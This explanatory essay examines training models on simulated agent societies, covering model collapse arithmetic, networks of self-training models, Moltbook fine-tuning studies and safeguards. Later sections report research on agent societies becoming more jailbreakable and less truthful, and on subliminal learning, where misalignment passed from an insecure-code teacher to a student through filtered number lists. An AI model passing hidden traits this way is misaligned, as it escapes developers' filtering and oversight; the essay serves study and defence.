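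People could also vote, but a vote may not produce a winner. Suppose three equally large groups rank the ways a bystander might respond to a queue-jumper:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Object loudly | Object quietly | Say nothing |
| B | Object quietly | Say nothing | Object loudly |
| C | Say nothing | Object loudly | Object quietly |

Two of the three groups prefer a loud objection to a quiet one, two prefer a quiet objection to silence, and two prefer silence to a loud objection. Whichever response the developer picks, two thirds of the people would prefer the same alternative. Averaging numerical ratings usually produces a winner, but it assumes that one person's 8 means the same as another's.

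## Training models on their own social output

A developer who has decided whose norms to teach may want to repeat the training. In the first round, agents act out scenes at a bus stop and rate one another, and the developer trains a model on the record. That model then plays the passengers in the next simulation, and the developer trains another model on the new record. The rounds cost little because they involve no people, but this also means that nobody restores a norm lost in an earlier round. Liu and colleagues kept the model they were training out of Sandbox to avoid this loop.

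### How chance removes a rare norm

Suppose that when someone steps out of a queue to buy a newspaper, the others keep that person's place in 2 per cent of cases and otherwise make them rejoin at the back. The chance that a record of 100 such scenes contains no kept place is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. A model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in a record with no kept places would never generate a scene with one, and neither would later models trained in the same way on its output.

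If the first record does include the norm, the number of examples still varies by chance from round to round, and sooner or later it may reach zero. We can measure diversity as the probability that two scenes picked at random treat the returning passenger differently. With pure resampling, where each model copies the frequencies in a record of N scenes, the expected diversity after t rounds is:

D_t = D_0 × (1 − 1/N)^t

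Diversity shrinks because any two new scenes have a 1 in N chance of tracing back to the same recorded scene, where N is the number of scenes in each round, and if they do, they can't differ. With 100 scenes a round, about half of the diversity is gone after 70 rounds. A norm that starts in 2 per cent of scenes has a slightly better than even chance of vanishing within five rounds. If the loop runs for long enough, the norm disappears in 98 per cent of cases and takes over in the other 2 per cent, so that everyone keeps places.

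Diversity falls much more slowly when the record is larger. With 1,000 scenes, the 2 per cent norm would almost never be missing from the first record, and diversity would take about 700 rounds to halve. But only scenes where the norm could appear count towards the 1,000. A simulation may produce 100,000 conversations but only 100 in which somebody leaves a queue.

### When the raters dislike the norm

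Most training methods favour the scenes that the agents rate highly. Suppose 2 per cent of scenes show someone keeping another person's place in a queue, and the agents mistake this for queue-jumping, so that these scenes are half as likely as others to enter the training data. After one round, their share falls to 1 per cent, and the chance that 100 selected scenes contain no example rises from 13 to 36 per cent. After ten rounds, about one scene in 50,000 would show a place being kept. Recording more scenes doesn't prevent this, because the loss comes from the agents' preference.

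The same process can spread a habit that people don't share. If the raters are twice as likely to pass scenes in which the queue-jumper apologises gracefully as other scenes, the graceful apologies could grow from 2 per cent of the record to more than half in six rounds.

Human data can limit the damage. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe each round's training data as a mixture of human data and the model's own output. If a share h of the scenes comes from people, who keep places 2 per cent of the time, and the raters halve the odds of the norm in the rest, its share in the next round is:

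p_next = h × 0.02 + (1 − h) × p / (2 − p)

Here p is the norm's share in the current round. The table shows where it settles, leaving out variation due to chance.

| Scenes from people in each round | Share of scenes with a kept place in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

When the raters are biased and a tenth of the data comes from people, the norm appears at less than a fifth of its real frequency. If the raters were unbiased, the same tenth would be nearly enough. Ten new human scenes in every 100 would keep diversity at about 95 per cent of its original level, and a human example of a kept place would come up every five or six rounds on average. So the amount of human data a developer needs depends mostly on how biased the raters are.

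### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

These calculations illustrate model collapse on a small scale. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained on earlier models' output lose rare events first and may end up with almost no variety. This happens because rare events can be left out of the training data by chance, a model may be unable to represent the data fully, and training may not find the best fit the model is capable of.

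In their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model generate a continuation of every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, later models predicted real articles noticeably worse. When they mixed in a random tenth of the original text each time, performance fell only slightly, although these models also trained for twice as many passes through the data.

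Their program searched for the most probable continuations instead of sampling freely, which probably removed rare material faster. Xie and Hu warn that conservative sampling settings have the same effect. A harness that always takes an agent's most likely reply would therefore lose kept places before anyone rates the scenes.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away old data. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Later models got worse at predicting the original kind of story when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but did as well as the first model or better when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. Extra data alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got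 worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that keeping old data limits the error in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If new data replace old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, round i adds error in proportion to 1/i², so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first round.

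In the queue example, keeping old data prevents chance from eroding much of the diversity. If each round adds 100 scenes to all the earlier ones, expected diversity never falls below 99 per cent of its level in the first record, although a norm missing from that record stays missing. Keeping old data slows the effect of the raters' bias but doesn't stop it. If the raters again halve the norm's odds in each new batch, its share of the accumulated data drops from 2 to 0.7 per cent after ten rounds and keeps falling towards zero, though far more slowly than when new data replace old data.

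The experiments also give a reason to measure more than average performance. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, accumulating data preserved the main differences, such as gender, but later models stopped generating glasses and accessories. A social simulation could likewise keep the rule about queueing and lose the exceptions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it shows that a loop can preserve a starting dataset, but it did not measure any variety that the two models had already left out.

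Later papers disagree about how well accumulation protects against collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can still be worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that each round may need new real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that regularly adding real data prevents collapse.

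Part of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if a model's error stays within a limit, but such a model can still be worse than one trained on human data. A developer teaching a model norms needs to know how large the error is and whose norms it affects.

### Several models that learn from one another

A simulated society can run on several base models, each of which later trains on the others' conversations. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, work out which models collapse in such a network. They draw an arrow from one model to another if the second learns from the first. A source is stable if nothing feeds into it, as with human data or a model that nobody retrains.

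Collapse here means that a model's error grows without limit compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of human data. This provably happens to any model that does not learn from a stable source, either directly or through other models, and to any model that learns, even indirectly, from such a model. Other models do not collapse.

Suppose that models A, B and C play the passengers and train only on one another's conversations. A developer trains an assistant mostly on human conversations but also on some of C's. A, B and C collapse, and so does the assistant, however little of its data comes from C. A steady supply of human data to A alone would fix this, because B and C learn from A. A single change can also cause collapse. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a frozen model supplies training data to a chain of others. If it starts to train on the output of one of those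 models, every model in the network collapses, including one that also trains on human data.

The proofs describe what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so a developer who stops after three rounds may never see the collapse they predict. They assume that every link supplies at least a fixed share of the data a model trains on, and that the amount of data per round doesn't grow too fast. They cover linear regression and a broader class of statistical estimators, and Wu and colleagues also ran experiments on two standard datasets of small images.

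The theory also assumes that every model, frozen or not, started from an unbiased sample of the same population, but commercial chatbots didn't. A frozen chatbot might keep a simulated society from drifting indefinitely, but it could also hold the society close to chatbot norms of politeness.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies networks in which every model has some real data of its own. It finds that models close to a steady state return to it if the weight of synthetic data is small enough. The limit depends on how sensitive each model is to the others' output and on how the models are linked, since errors can grow as they travel round a loop. Experiments on artificial data and small images agreed with the theory.

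Training can be stable and still reduce differences that the models are supposed to keep. Wei and colleagues show that models become more alike when they learn from one another, even when each keeps its own real data. Suppose a developer trains one model for each group in the handshake example, where the majority rated shaking hands 8 and the minority rated it 2. Each model takes half of its data from its own group and half from the other model. If the models simply average what they learn, their ratings settle at 6 and 4. Neither model collapses, but their ratings are only 2 points apart, while the groups' ratings are 6 points apart.

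Some theoretical results on repeated learning are more encouraging. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a model in which each generation of learners trains on data from the one before. Over generations, the learners settle into a stable structure instead of deteriorating. The networks are far simpler than language models, and a stable set of norms could still differ from any that people hold.

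### Does an isolated society have to become unsafe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a stronger claim. They argue that a society of agents can't keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from people and stay safe, all at once. By safe they mean close to an ideal distribution of outputs, π*, that reflects human values. If Θ_t stands for all the agents' settings in round t, isolation means that the next settings depend on π* only through the current ones. A standard theorem of information theory then gives:

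I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

I is mutual information, which measures how much information the agents' settings contain about human values. The inequality means that an isolated society can't gain information about human values that it didn't start with. If the first agents have no information about how a particular village treats latecomers, they can't get it by talking to each other.

But the two sides of the inequality can be equal, as in a society whose agents never changed and so lost no information. Information about human values is also neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour. An agent that always did the opposite of what people approve of would carry plenty of that information, and a society could become safer by making better use of the information it already has. Pang and colleagues' MATRIX comes close to an example of such a society, since a model with no safety training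 improved by criticising its own answers, though people had written the simulator's instructions.

Wang and colleagues therefore need a further assumption to get a decline, which is that the model becomes less likely to produce a behaviour if nothing similar appears in a round's data. This is often plausible, and it is how kept places disappeared in the resampling example. They then consider a society in which some safe behaviours are already so rare that they are usually absent from the data. They conclude that such a society "typically moves" away from the ideal, which is a much weaker claim than the impossibility they announce at the start.

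The safety measure also counts lost variety as lost safety. If a society stopped holding people's places in the queue and sent everyone to the back instead, its score would fall even if nobody came to harm. This scoring is reasonable for a developer who wants to teach a range of human norms, but a lower score isn't evidence that the society would become dangerous.

Wang and colleagues offer posts from Moltbook as evidence, including some about the lobster religion Crustafarianism. But people steered many of Moltbook's agents, and the site didn't retrain the models behind them, so it was neither isolated nor self-training as the theory defines those terms.

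Their measurements on two closed systems are more relevant. Both ran on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another answered them, and each trained on the results. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in a memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with a program designed to make models comply with harmful requests and tested them on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model gives true answers instead of common falsehoods.

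In both systems, attacks succeeded more often as the rounds went on. In the self-training system, the average harmfulness of replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Truthfulness fell in both systems, but faster in the one with the memory.

These results are a good reason to test a model after every round, but they don't show that isolation caused the decline. Wang and colleagues didn't compare these agents with ones that trained for equally long on questions written by people, or that stored equally long summaries of human discussions. Qi and colleagues (2023), whose harmfulness scale they use, had already reported that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken an aligned model's safety. The starting score was 3.6, so the attacks worked fairly well before the loop had done much. The agents' task was to ask and answer questions, with no norms to enforce.

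### Training on Moltbook and on Reddit

Brach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 232,000 Moltbook posts and, separately, on the same number of Reddit posts, the kind of comparison that Wang and colleagues lacked. They trained at three strengths and measured how often each model picked the true answer on TruthfulQA.

| Strength of training | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
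| None | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

The experiment doesn't show that it mattered whether agents or people wrote the posts. Training on agents' posts produced a fall from 36.6 to 18.7 per cent, but the same amount of Reddit text produced 85 per cent of that fall (last column). At low strength, the Reddit model did worse than the one trained on agents' posts.

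The researchers also had DeepSeek-3.2 score the models' answers to open questions for alignment. The original model scored 93 out of 100. The Moltbook models scored between 80 and 93 and the Reddit models between 75 and 93, with large margins of error. Brach and colleagues conclude that developers should treat Moltbook much like other unfiltered social media, but also screen it for passwords and the many links back to Moltbook.

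The study covers one base model and a single round of training. The high-strength Moltbook model scored lower than its Reddit counterpart, but nobody knows whether the gap would grow if the trained models wrote the next set of Moltbook posts. Brach and colleagues suspect that upvotes would make posts in such a loop more agreeable and approval-seeking, but they trained on posts without using the votes.

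### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out bad scenes may not be enough to stop a model from inheriting its teacher's faults. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a student model built on the same base model became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

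The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that the increase was from 12 to over 60 per cent. It also describes a more worrying test with GPT-4.1, in which the researchers first trained the teacher to write insecure computer code, which made it behave badly in other ways too. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. About 10 per cent of the student's answers to ordinary questions were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student trained on correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the figure was about 8 per cent.

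The effect depends on a shared base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small step of training on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. In their tests with numbers, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that transfer relies on features specific to each model. Putting the data in a prompt instead of training on them had no effect.

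Suppose a developer simulates a society whose agents all run on the model it intends to train, and the agents are too forgiving. Even if the developer deletes every scene in which somebody forgives a queue-jumper, the remaining scenes, about bus fares or the weather, might still make the next model more forgiving. Nobody has tested this on a simulated society.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all of a model's parameters were trained. It appeared only with LoRA, which uses less computing power by training a small add-on to the model. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing text at the start of a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent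 without a system prompt.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) partly corrected this in November. After training on about 26,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model chose cats 3 per cent of the time with full fine-tuning and 87 per cent of the time with the smallest add-on. But more data strengthened the effect, and with far more data, full fine-tuning transferred the preference too. Methods that keep a model close to its original settings, which developers might use as a precaution, also strengthened the transfer.

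Feng and colleagues also discuss "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests in words. Draganov and colleagues removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preference, yet it still passed to students from other model families trained on the remaining answers. Later studies attribute this to faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and models can often spot once they know to look. Transcripts of a simulated society are also ordinary language, so they could carry such traces.

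### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Norms lost by chance | Norms lost through biased ratings | Traits hidden in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping all earlier data | Prevents most losses after the first record | Slows them | Little help |
| New human data in every round | Brings lost norms back | Limits the loss | Dilutes them at best |
| A different base model for the student | No help | Helps only if the new model also does the rating and lacks the bias | Blocks most transfer through numbers, less through ordinary language |
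| Tracking minority norms | Reveals the loss | Reveals the loss | Reveals only traits that somebody tests for |

Of the safeguards in the table, only new human data can add a norm that the first agents lacked, and only if it comes from people who hold that norm. Even if a tenth of every batch came from people, those people might include nobody from the religious minority in the handshake example. Developers also need to check that the data comes from people, since Wu and colleagues point out that model-written text has already appeared in annotations by paid crowdworkers.

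If biased ratings are the main problem, people's time may be better spent reviewing scenes that the agents rejected. In the queue example, a reviewer would find more kept places in 100 rejected scenes than in 100 accepted ones, and could point out the raters' mistake. Changing the rating instructions would then help in every later round.

Using a different base model is cheap and worth doing, but the new raters may share the old ones' mistake about kept places.

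Wang and colleagues propose comparing the agents with the original model every few rounds and going back to an earlier version if the agents have drifted too far. This limits the damage, though it can't correct faults the original model already had. They also suggest making the agents' output more random, or having the agents forget part of what they have learned. Their own inequality implies that neither would give the agents any new information about human values.

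Xie and Hu recommend watching for falling variety in a model's wording and for worse performance on rare cases. But varied wording can hide the loss of a norm, because a model may phrase the same behaviour in many ways. Counting examples is also slow when a norm is rare. Suppose the share of people leaving a queue whose places are kept for them fell from 2 to 1 per cent. A developer would need about 1,000 scenes of people leaving a queue to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change.

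It is easier to set up situations that call for the norm. Before the first round, the developer could ask people who follow minority norms for questions, such as how to decline a handshake politely, and for answers they find acceptable. The developer would keep these out of the training data and ask the model the same questions after every round. If 45 of 50 answers were acceptable at the start but only 30 are after the third round, the developer can go back to the second round's model and look for the scenes that the raters threw out.
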